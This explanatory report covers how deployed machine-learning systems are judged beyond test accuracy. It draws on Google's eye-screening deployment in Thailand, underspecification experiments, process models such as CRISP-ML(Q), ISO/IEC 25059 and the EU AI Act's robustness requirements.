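# Judging deployed machine-learning systems by more than accuracy: robustness, explainability, scalability, compute demand and model complexity

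## What accuracy measures, and what else a system in use must do

In machine learning, a developer makes software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Developers usually choose between models by accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Once people depend on a model, it also has to handle inputs unlike its examples and answer many users in time, on hardware its owner can afford. Sometimes it also has to give reasons for its answers. Some engineers and researchers think accuracy should still come first, while others want a separate requirement, with its own test, for each of these other properties.

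### Eye screening in Thailand

A Google system for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, is one of the better-documented cases in which a good laboratory score did not show whether a system would work in practice. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks.

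Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared software with the people who graded retinal photographs in the national programme. The software's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a test catches, was 97% for images that called for a referral, against about 74% for the human graders. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases a test clears, was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. A panel of specialists had settled the right answers mainly where the software and the grader disagreed, which inflates the results for both. After correction for this, the estimates of sensitivity fell to 86% for the software and 61% for the graders.

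The comparison excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images because the software, the human grader or both could not grade them. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues wrote that excluding them may have inflated the software's performance.

Google researcher Emma Beede and a team visited eleven Thai clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them use the system. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics short of resources could supply. Developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected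 more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images it rejected to see a specialist on another day, which was hard for people without a car or a day off work.

The connection also caused delays. The software ran on remote servers, so each photograph had to be uploaded first, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that this took 60 to 90 seconds an image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

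There was some basis for rejecting unclear images, because a blurred photograph can hide the lesion that matters. In the earlier study, the software and the local grader sometimes disagreed about whether an image could be graded, and specialists who reviewed a sample of these images agreed with the software 71% of the time. The team could still change what happened after a rejection. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, in place of an automatic referral. The fieldwork also found that the system let nurses identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

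The software's accuracy held up well in a trial at nine Thai primary care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked each image, a difference that could be due to chance. Laboratory estimates of how well the software reads a usable photograph were therefore roughly right, but the laboratory tests had not measured how often a clinic would produce such a photograph or how long the result would take to arrive.

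Rejection rates have since varied widely with the setting. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, found that the same system rejected 20.9% of 4,537 photographs as ungradable, while expert graders could not grade 13.1%. The developers had chosen the rejection threshold to protect the diagnostic model's accuracy by passing it better images. About a third of patients over 60 had an ungradable image, compared with 15% of younger patients. In remote Western Australia, *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) recorded a rejection rate of only 2.1% for Google's system, on 188 images from an automated table-top camera. A competing product could not grade almost 13% of the same images, though ophthalmologists could read more than half of those. The Australian sample is small,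 but a range from 2% to over 20% for one product suggests that the rejection rate cannot be predicted from the model alone.

By March 2026, the system had provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, some with a result in two minutes, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026).

### Where an accuracy figure comes from

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The trained model then computes outputs for new inputs, which is called inference. A model can fit its training examples perfectly by storing them and still do badly on new inputs, so developers keep some labelled data out of training.

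*Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual division of data into three parts. Developers use the training part to set the model's parameters, the validation part to choose settings that training does not fix, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, and the test part, or held-out test set, to estimate final performance. If developers adjust the model after seeing the test score, they begin to fit it to the test set, and the score gradually rises without any gain on new cases.

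Accuracy is then simple division:

accuracy = correct outputs ÷ test cases

Measured accuracy is an estimate whose precision depends on the number of test cases. For a model that scores 97% on 1,000 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000), or about half a percentage point, so the true figure probably lies between 96% and 98%. That margin accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It applies to later use only if the new cases come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test cases. Statisticians then say that both sets follow the same distribution, and they use the term "distribution shift" when the distributions differ.

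*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) lists three ordinary ways the assumption fails. The world changes, quickly for share prices but hardly at all for the appearance of elephants. Sensors age and grow noisy. Somebody updates related software so that a signal arrives in different units, without telling the people who run the model. In all three cases, the model gets worse at its job while its old test score stays the same. The Thai clinics added a fourth case, in which the test data differ from the data in use from the first day because somebody has removed the difficult examples. This practice is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of studies of AI eye screening, cites an earlier survey that found about 30 studies that left ungradable images out of their reported results. If a system grades 80%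 of patients and is right about 95% of those, it gives a correct answer to 76% of all patients.

### How a useless model can be 97% accurate

Accuracy can mislead even when the test data are perfectly representative. If 30 of 1,000 machine parts are faulty, a model that passes every part is right about the 970 sound ones, so it is 97% accurate but finds no faults. A second model that catches 27 of the 30 faults and raises a false alarm on 40 sound parts is right 957 times, so it is 95.7% accurate. A factory would prefer the second model despite its lower accuracy.

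The reason is visible once accuracy is split into its two components. If p is the share of cases that are faulty, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

When 3% of parts are faulty (p = 0.03), a model's results on those parts can contribute at most three percentage points to its accuracy. The other 97 depend on not flagging sound parts as faulty.

In the Indian photographs that experts could grade, 3.7% showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages. For these stages, Brant and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, which by the formula gives an accuracy of about 96.4%. A program that never reported severe or proliferative disease would have almost the same accuracy, 96.3%, but would miss all the patients at these stages, who are in danger of going blind.

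The remedy is to report the two kinds of error separately, with the cost of each. Siebert and colleagues point out that a false alarm and a miss may differ greatly in cost. Suppose a missed fault costs the factory €100 and a false alarm €5. The model that passes everything then costs €3,000 per 1,000 parts, and the second model €500. If the costs were different enough, the order would reverse, so choosing a measure already involves a judgement about the use. People often use "accuracy" loosely for any score of this kind, including sensitivity and specificity. Better scores solve the problem with rare faults, but they don't account for problems such as a slow connection.

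### Six properties and three levels of success

The Thai case gives examples of demands that no score of correctness covers, but it does not organize them systematically. Studer and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, proposed a system called CRISP-ML(Q) in a 2020 preprint, revised in 2021. It is a process model, an ordered list of the tasks in a project with checks for each. It extends CRISP-DM, an older industry standard for data mining that has no phase for monitoring a model after deployment. At the modelling stage, CRISP-ML(Q) calls for evaluating every candidate model on at least six properties.

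| Property | Definition in CRISP-ML(Q), paraphrased | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does on data it has not seen | A sorting machine reads the handwritten postcode correctly on most letters |
| Robustness | How well it withstands inconsistent inputs and failures where it runs | Dictation software still works in a moving car |
| Scalability | Its ability to handle high data volume in production | A bank's fraud check keeps up with card payments in the week before Christmas |
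| Explainability | Whether people can explain it, directly or after the fact | A loan officer can tell an applicant which entries lowered the score |
| Model complexity | Whether its capacity suits the complexity of the data | A straight line is enough to relate taxi fares to distance |
| Resource demand | What it needs in order to be deployed | A phone keyboard suggests words without draining the battery |

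Studer and colleagues call the last five "soft measures" and let each project decide how to weight them, noting that explainability or robustness might matter more than accuracy in practice. Robustness, scalability, explainability and resource demand are set at the start of a project, as requirements that follow from where the model will run. Developers then look for the best-performing model that meets them. Model complexity is considered only later, during model selection. A model with too little capacity misses real patterns, while one with too much learns accidents of the training data and costs more to run. Studer and colleagues advise starting with a simple model as a baseline and adding capacity only where each step proves worthwhile.

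Some of these definitions, such as those of scalability and resource demand, describe properties of the model, but the queue in Thailand came from the connection between clinic and server. Siebert and colleagues address this by sorting qualities into five "views": the model, the data, the surrounding system, the infrastructure and the environment. Under this scheme, the upload time belongs to the infrastructure and the dim examination room to the environment, so testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. The researchers developed the scheme from one industrial case, a Fujitsu program that sorts purchase requests, and formal standards have since adopted similar lists.

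CRISP-ML(Q) also separates three levels at which a project can succeed, and illustrates them with a factory that wants to automate a quality check. The manual check fails in 3% of cases, so the business criterion is a failure rate below 3%. For the developers, this translates into a machine-learning criterion of accuracy above 97%. The economic criterion is the saving per part from automation.

The earlier arithmetic shows how a model can meet the second-level criterion but not the first. If 29 parts in 1,000 are faulty, a model that passes everything is 97.1% accurate and meets the machine-learning criterion, but the factory ships every faulty part it makes. Studer and colleagues seem aware of this danger, since they add that the data scientists might also optimise the true-positive rate, another name for sensitivity. A system can also meet the first two criteria and fail the economic one,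 because a check that finds nearly every fault still loses money if the cameras, computers and maintenance cost more than the inspectors did. Studer and colleagues therefore ask that all three criteria be measurable and consistent with one another before anyone trains a model. They also state that their process is not meant for safety-critical systems, which may need further checks.

The six properties leave out fairness (whether a model's errors or decisions fall more heavily on some groups of people), privacy (whether it exposes personal data) and security (whether an attacker can misuse or damage it). CRISP-ML(Q) mentions that a project may also have to assess fairness. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorted 163 papers by topic, and the largest group, with 38 papers, dealt with quality, security, ethics and assessment. Fairness, privacy and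 security each have a large literature and their own disputes. This report deals with the five properties that CRISP-ML(Q) lists alongside performance.

All the models so far choose from a short list of outputs (faulty or sound, refer or clear). A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and a question may have many acceptable answers. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. Its accuracy is the share of tasks it completes, and it may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

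## The case for putting accuracy first

People who put accuracy first seldom deny that a system in use must also be fast and affordable. They argue that developers should first find the model that predicts best and test it on new cases, then work on the other properties. They expect some of those properties to improve along with accuracy, and cost to matter less as computing gets cheaper.

### Breiman's two boxes

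The statistician Leo Breiman worked for thirteen years as a freelance consultant before joining the University of California, Berkeley, in 1980. One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine but could not find or pay enough chemists to read the measurements. Breiman fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others. The tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. When he described the method to a friend on the Berkeley faculty, the friend first asked what model he had assumed for the data.

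Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, criticized how most of his fellow statisticians built models. He pictured nature as a closed box that takes in measurements and produces outcomes. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, fitted it to data and drew conclusions from it. Breiman objected that those conclusions describe the formula, and may be false if the formula matches nature badly. He also found the usual checks too weak to detect a bad match. When he simulated data with seven input variables, standard tests accepted a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved. He proposed giving the model the same inputs as nature and comparing their outputs. Measuring accuracy on a held-out test set makes this comparison for many cases.

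The most accurate models of the time were hard to understand. Breiman graded a single decision tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. A random forest, his preferred method, grows perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness in its data and choice of questions, and combines their votes. On a letter-recognition task, the forest got 3.4% of cases wrong, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. It made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he tried, though on diabetes the error rate fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Since nobody can follow 100 trees at once, he gave the forest an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that it was soundest to pursue accuracy first and then try to understand the reasons for it.

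Breiman thought an accurate model would be the better guide to those reasons even if it was opaque, and he used the records of 155 hepatitis patients to show this. Thirty-two had died, so predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. He compared a random forest with logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each variable a weight. To find which variables the forest relied on, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose.

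| Model | Variables used | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11, which it ranked highest | 22.9% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12, one of the two it ranked highest | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |

A doctor who trusted the regression's weights would have focused on two variables that, on their own, predicted worse than simply assuming every patient would survive. The forest identified one variable that carried most of the useful information. Breiman wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." The example is small, since the gap between the two full models is about eight patients. It also offers some support for simple models, because once the forest had identified the right variable, a formula using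 that variable alone beat the full regression.

In a reply printed with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer medical X-rays. No held-out test set can check such a prediction, because nobody has yet made the change. Breiman agreed that in such cases it was reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. In another reply, Bradley Efron of Stanford warned that comparisons can easily favor new methods, because researchers may put less effort into tuning the old ones.

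Bruce Hoadley disputed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose clients insisted on models they could understand. One of his scorecards, which add up points for facts about a customer, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 internal weights on the same data. He also noted that a test set usually samples today's population, but customers change, so the company rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. Breiman accepted the point about change and recommended using new data. Rudin (2025) sides with Hoadley on simplicity in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that statisticians can reach Breiman's goals without the limitations that worried him.

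### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 for putting accuracy first in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of use it is still unclear why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. Theories about why a treatment should work have been less reliable. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why each would work.

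London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". London contrasted medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand causes well enough that their explanation of a bridge is a good reason to trust it. When theory is weak, choosing a more explainable model over a more accurate one means missing more diagnoses in return for an explanation that may be wrong.

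London argued that each system should be used only for decisions for which somebody has proved its accuracy. He was responding to a well-known case that seems to count against putting accuracy first. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that relied on the network might have sent asthma patients home, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network had correctly predicted who was likely to die under usual care, and that the danger came from using it for a different decision.

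Such proof requires far more than a good score on held-out data. London asked for tests on several data sets, trials that compare the system with usual care and measure results that matter to patients, and continued checks after deployment. By that standard, neither the laboratory comparison of the Thai eye-screening software nor the later trial at nine clinics was enough, though the trial came closer.

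Other ethicists object that a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it properly. A doctor who cannot see why a system raised an alarm may dismiss a correct one or follow a false one, so a less accurate system that is easier to understand could leave patients healthier. A trial that measured patients' health could test this for a particular system. If patients did better with the system that was easier to understand, London's own criterion would favour it. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found the case against unexplained systems compelling where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole.

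### A shared score and the bitter lesson

A single accuracy figure also lets people compare methods that work in very different ways. Bell Labs used a collection of handwritten postcode digits to test many kinds of program. Breiman reported error rates of 5.1% for a neural network designed for those digits, 6.2% for an ordinary random forest and 4.1% for a support vector machine. Anyone could rank the three without understanding how they worked. With five or six measures, one method will often do better on some and worse on others, so the ranking depends on how people weight the measures.

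Language models now face hundreds of tests, and researchers have combined many of these into one score. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale so that people can compare them over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group gave six models real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the index. Their high rank did not show whether they were good enough for the job.

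Shared scores also let researchers see which approaches do best over decades. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods able to use ever more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outdid systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

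Sutton attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat the supply as fixed build in their own knowledge to compensate, which complicates their programs in ways that later stop them from using the extra computation. If Sutton is right, a developer who restricts a model to concepts people find natural, to keep it understandable, may be giving up future accuracy.

Sutton conceded that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and many projects have short deadlines. A hospital that needs a working system by spring cannot wait for a general method to overtake a specialized one. His examples also come from fields where more data were available or easy to make. A Go program can generate data by playing itself millions of times, but more computing power cannot add patients to a set of 155 hepatitis records. Sutton was advising researchers about where progress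 comes from, and his advice applies to a deployed system only where data and computing power can keep growing.

### How quickly an expensive model becomes cheap

The most accurate model is often expensive to run, but that cost may soon fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

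In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a more than 700-fold drop. Such declines slow over time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

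Other researchers have found slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also measured the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) and Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used many models' prices to estimate what the same capability costs at different dates, a method economists apply to goods whose quality changes.

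| Source | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed level of performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price at equal capability, speed and other features | About 3.3-fold (70%) |
| Zhu | Posted price at equal capability | About 2.1-fold (52%) |

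The lowest estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend shifted by two-thirds of its original size. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

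How long a buyer must wait depends on how fast prices fall. If a model costs c times what the buyer can afford, and the price of the same capability falls r-fold a year, the wait is ln c ÷ ln r years. For a model 100 times too expensive, that is less than two years at Epoch's rate and more than six at Zhu's. The buyer must also be willing to change models, and to test the system again each time, because *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that versions already on sale mostly keep their prices, while new versions offer more capability for the money.

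A buyer who always wants the highest accuracy benefits less from falling prices, because the best score keeps rising. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that a fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but that accuracy on many tasks also rises with spending on running the model.

Cheaper computing doesn't remove fixed limits on time or power. Slow uploads delayed patients in the Thai clinics, and would have done so even if the model had been free to run. A car's braking system has to respond within a fraction of a second, and a hearing aid has to run on a tiny battery. A later model may reach the same accuracy within those limits, but designers have to meet them with the models available today.

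### Predictions that experiments can check

If accuracy measures how closely a model copies the process behind the data, more accurate models should also be more robust. Models that score higher on the original test set should usually score higher on changed data too. Large differences on changed data between equally accurate models would count against this view, because the test score would not have measured something that matters in use.

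The prediction about consistency follows partly from arithmetic. If a system gets 99% of tasks right on each of two runs, its errors can affect at most 2% of the tasks, so it gets at least 98% right both times. At 70% accuracy, it is guaranteed to get only 40% right both times, and two systems with that score could differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees consistency on the tasks tested, but at the moderate success rates common for agents on hard tasks, consistency can only be measured through repeated runs.

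People who put accuracy first expect that if a model is too expensive for a task today, an affordable one will match it within a few years. They would be wrong about any task where several generations of cheaper models still failed to reach the required accuracy, or where the necessary computation never fit within the available time and power.

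## The case for separate requirements

Two models with the same test score may not work equally well in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) at Google trained the same model many times and found that copies with almost identical test scores could behave very differently on changed data. This is the main argument for separate requirements, because developers who cannot tell a sound copy from an unsound one by its test score need other tests.

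### Why a test set does not settle the choice of model

A simple model of an epidemic shows the problem with only two unknown numbers. The rate β is how many people one infected person infects per day while nearly everybody is still susceptible, and D is how many days an infected person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate that depends on both:

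growth rate = β − 1/D

Suppose the early records show a growth rate of 0.2 a day. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 fits them, and so does one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. No held-out data from the same early weeks can separate the two. Yet they lead to very different epidemics. With R = βD, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R) ÷ R

which gives 1.5% for the first pair of values and 48% for the other. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an outbreak, equally good fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the program happened to start its search.

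A neural network has millions of parameters, the numbers set during training, and many combinations of their values can fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models from the same data and model design, all with about the same score on held-out data. Training usually starts from random parameter values, and a number called the random seed determines which ones. Changing the seed produces a different model, and the developer usually has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

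Underspecification is different from a flaw in the data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one skin-cancer classifier came to rely on the ink. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis, models that used it did better on the training data, and retraining with a new random seed would not have helped. When a training process is underspecified, some of the models it could produce may be sound, but the developer cannot use the test set to identify them.

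To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times with small changes, often only to the random seed, and confirmed that the copies had nearly equal test scores. They then ran stress tests, which check a particular behavior that the ordinary test set does not. A stress test may score one group of patients separately, use data from a new source, or alter an input in a way that should not change the answer. If the copies differ much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, a model's ordinary test score does not determine that behavior.

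### Fifty copies of an image classifier

In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for recognizing objects, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their seed. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. These copies shared most of their training and differed only in the final stage. The stress tests used test photographs artificially damaged at the highest level, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

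| Test photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
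| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For ResNet-50, that is half a percentage point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not reliably have improved accuracy on the damaged ones, since the researchers found no clear correlation between the two. The copies also made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on 51% of ObjectNet's own photographs.

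However, the seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy, and most of the loss came from something all 50 copies shared. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, and even the best copy must have done badly. BiT, which was more accurate on ordinary photographs, also did better on every stress test, as people who put accuracy first would expect. The experiment is evidence against using accuracy to choose between models with similar scores, a choice developers often face at the end of a project.

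### The same test on medical models

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, using photographs from four types of camera, then tested the copies on photographs from a fifth type. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Small samples give noisier scores, and there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. The researchers allowed for this and found that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. They also compared how well two copies' risk estimates matched the actual frequency of disease, and found almost no difference for the familiar cameras but a clear one for the new camera. A clinic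 that bought a new camera might therefore find that its risk scores no longer meant what they used to, and it could not have predicted this from the old test results. The evidence comes from a single unfamiliar camera, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Another medical experiment suggests that an extra requirement need not reduce accuracy. The researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On a 100-point score that rewards finding true cases with few false alarms, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread further apart because the versions relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests. When two copies differed only in their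 seed, most of the decisions that changed in one copy were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

Those habits vary between hospitals, so a buyer might reasonably require a model not to depend on them. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues expect that such requirements won't reduce test accuracy wherever underspecification is the main problem, since the developer is only choosing among models that are already equally accurate. In the skin-cancer example, by contrast, a ban on using the ink would probably lower the test score.

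Someone who puts accuracy first could reply that a stress test still measures accuracy, but on better-chosen data. London's demand for proof of accuracy in each intended use would cover a new camera or a new hospital. The two positions are close here, but somebody still has to decide which changes the model must withstand. D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one stress test was often a poor predictor of success on another, so a general test of robustness could easily miss the change that matters to a particular user. They also concluded that a stress-test result applies to one trained model and not to its design, so developers should repeat the tests after retraining.

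Speed, energy use and explanations need separate requirements because a test set measures only whether a model's outputs are right. A model can take a millisecond or a minute to produce the same outputs.

### From argument to international standard

Software engineers had a method for writing such requirements long before machine learning became common. They use a quality model, a structured list of defined properties, to agree on what a product must do and how to test it. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 contains a widely used quality model that covers properties such as reliability, security and ease of maintenance.

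In a standard numbered 25059, ISO/IEC (2023) extended this model to AI systems. The extension changes the entry for functional correctness, the standard's term for giving correct results, because people expect a certain error rate from machine learning. It also adds five properties to the model of the product itself:

| New property | Meaning, paraphrased | Parent category |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system keeps giving correct results under any circumstances | Reliability |
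| Functional adaptability | It learns from data or its earlier actions and uses this in later predictions | Functional suitability |
| User controllability | A user can intervene in time | Usability |
| Transparency | The people concerned receive appropriate information about the system | Usability |
| Intervenability | An operator can step in to prevent harm | Security |

The security category comes from arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a guide for software architects. The standard's separate list on the effects of using a system adds the mitigation of social and ethical risks.

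Of the five properties that CRISP-ML(Q) places alongside performance, ISO/IEC added only robustness as a new entry. The general model already covered resource demand under "performance efficiency". Explainability appears only in supporting text, for example as something transparency can assist. ISO/IEC also warn that robustness, efficiency and correctness can conflict, and that more adaptability is not always better, because a system that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes.

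A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is under way. The draft's foreword, included in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, lists environmental sustainability as a new property, along with a separate quality model for AI services. Voting on the draft ran from December 18, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed it at the "close of voting" stage. The 2023 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

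### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these properties in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the article reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

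On robustness, the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. It suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also protect it against tampering with training data and against adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make the model err.

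Article 15 contains no minimum figures. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the provisions. Leaving out figures has an advantage, since no single accuracy threshold would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. However, a developer cannot tell from the article alone how much robustness is enough.

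The requirements do not apply yet. They were generally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only after a significant change in design, though high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason the regulation gives for the delay is that technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late.

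### Thirty properties for one component

The ISO/IEC list mixes properties of a model with properties of the whole product, which causes trouble when one team builds the model and another builds everything around it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute therefore wrote a list for the machine-learning component alone, meaning the trained model and the software that prepares its data. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of co-existence, a product's ability to share computers with other products without harming them. The model's developers cannot test this on their own, but they can test how quickly the model responds and how much memory it uses.

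Lewis and colleagues collected 163 properties from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, one of them from the travel company Booking.com, and merged duplicates to get 80 groups. They kept the 44 that a team could test on the component, then combined and reworked these into 30 properties. They left out scalability because they judged it mainly a property of the whole system.

| Category | Number of properties | Example |
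|---|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | 4 | Monitorability |
| Confidence | 3 | Explainability |
| Consistency | 2 | Repeatability |
| Continued operation | 6 | Robustness |
| Maintenance and evolution | 7 | Retrainability |
| Responsible AI | 6 | Fairness |
| Security and privacy | 2 | Privacy |

Deciding which properties belonged to the component and which to the system took judgment. Four team members sorted them separately, and their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.54 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and another team might well have produced a different list.

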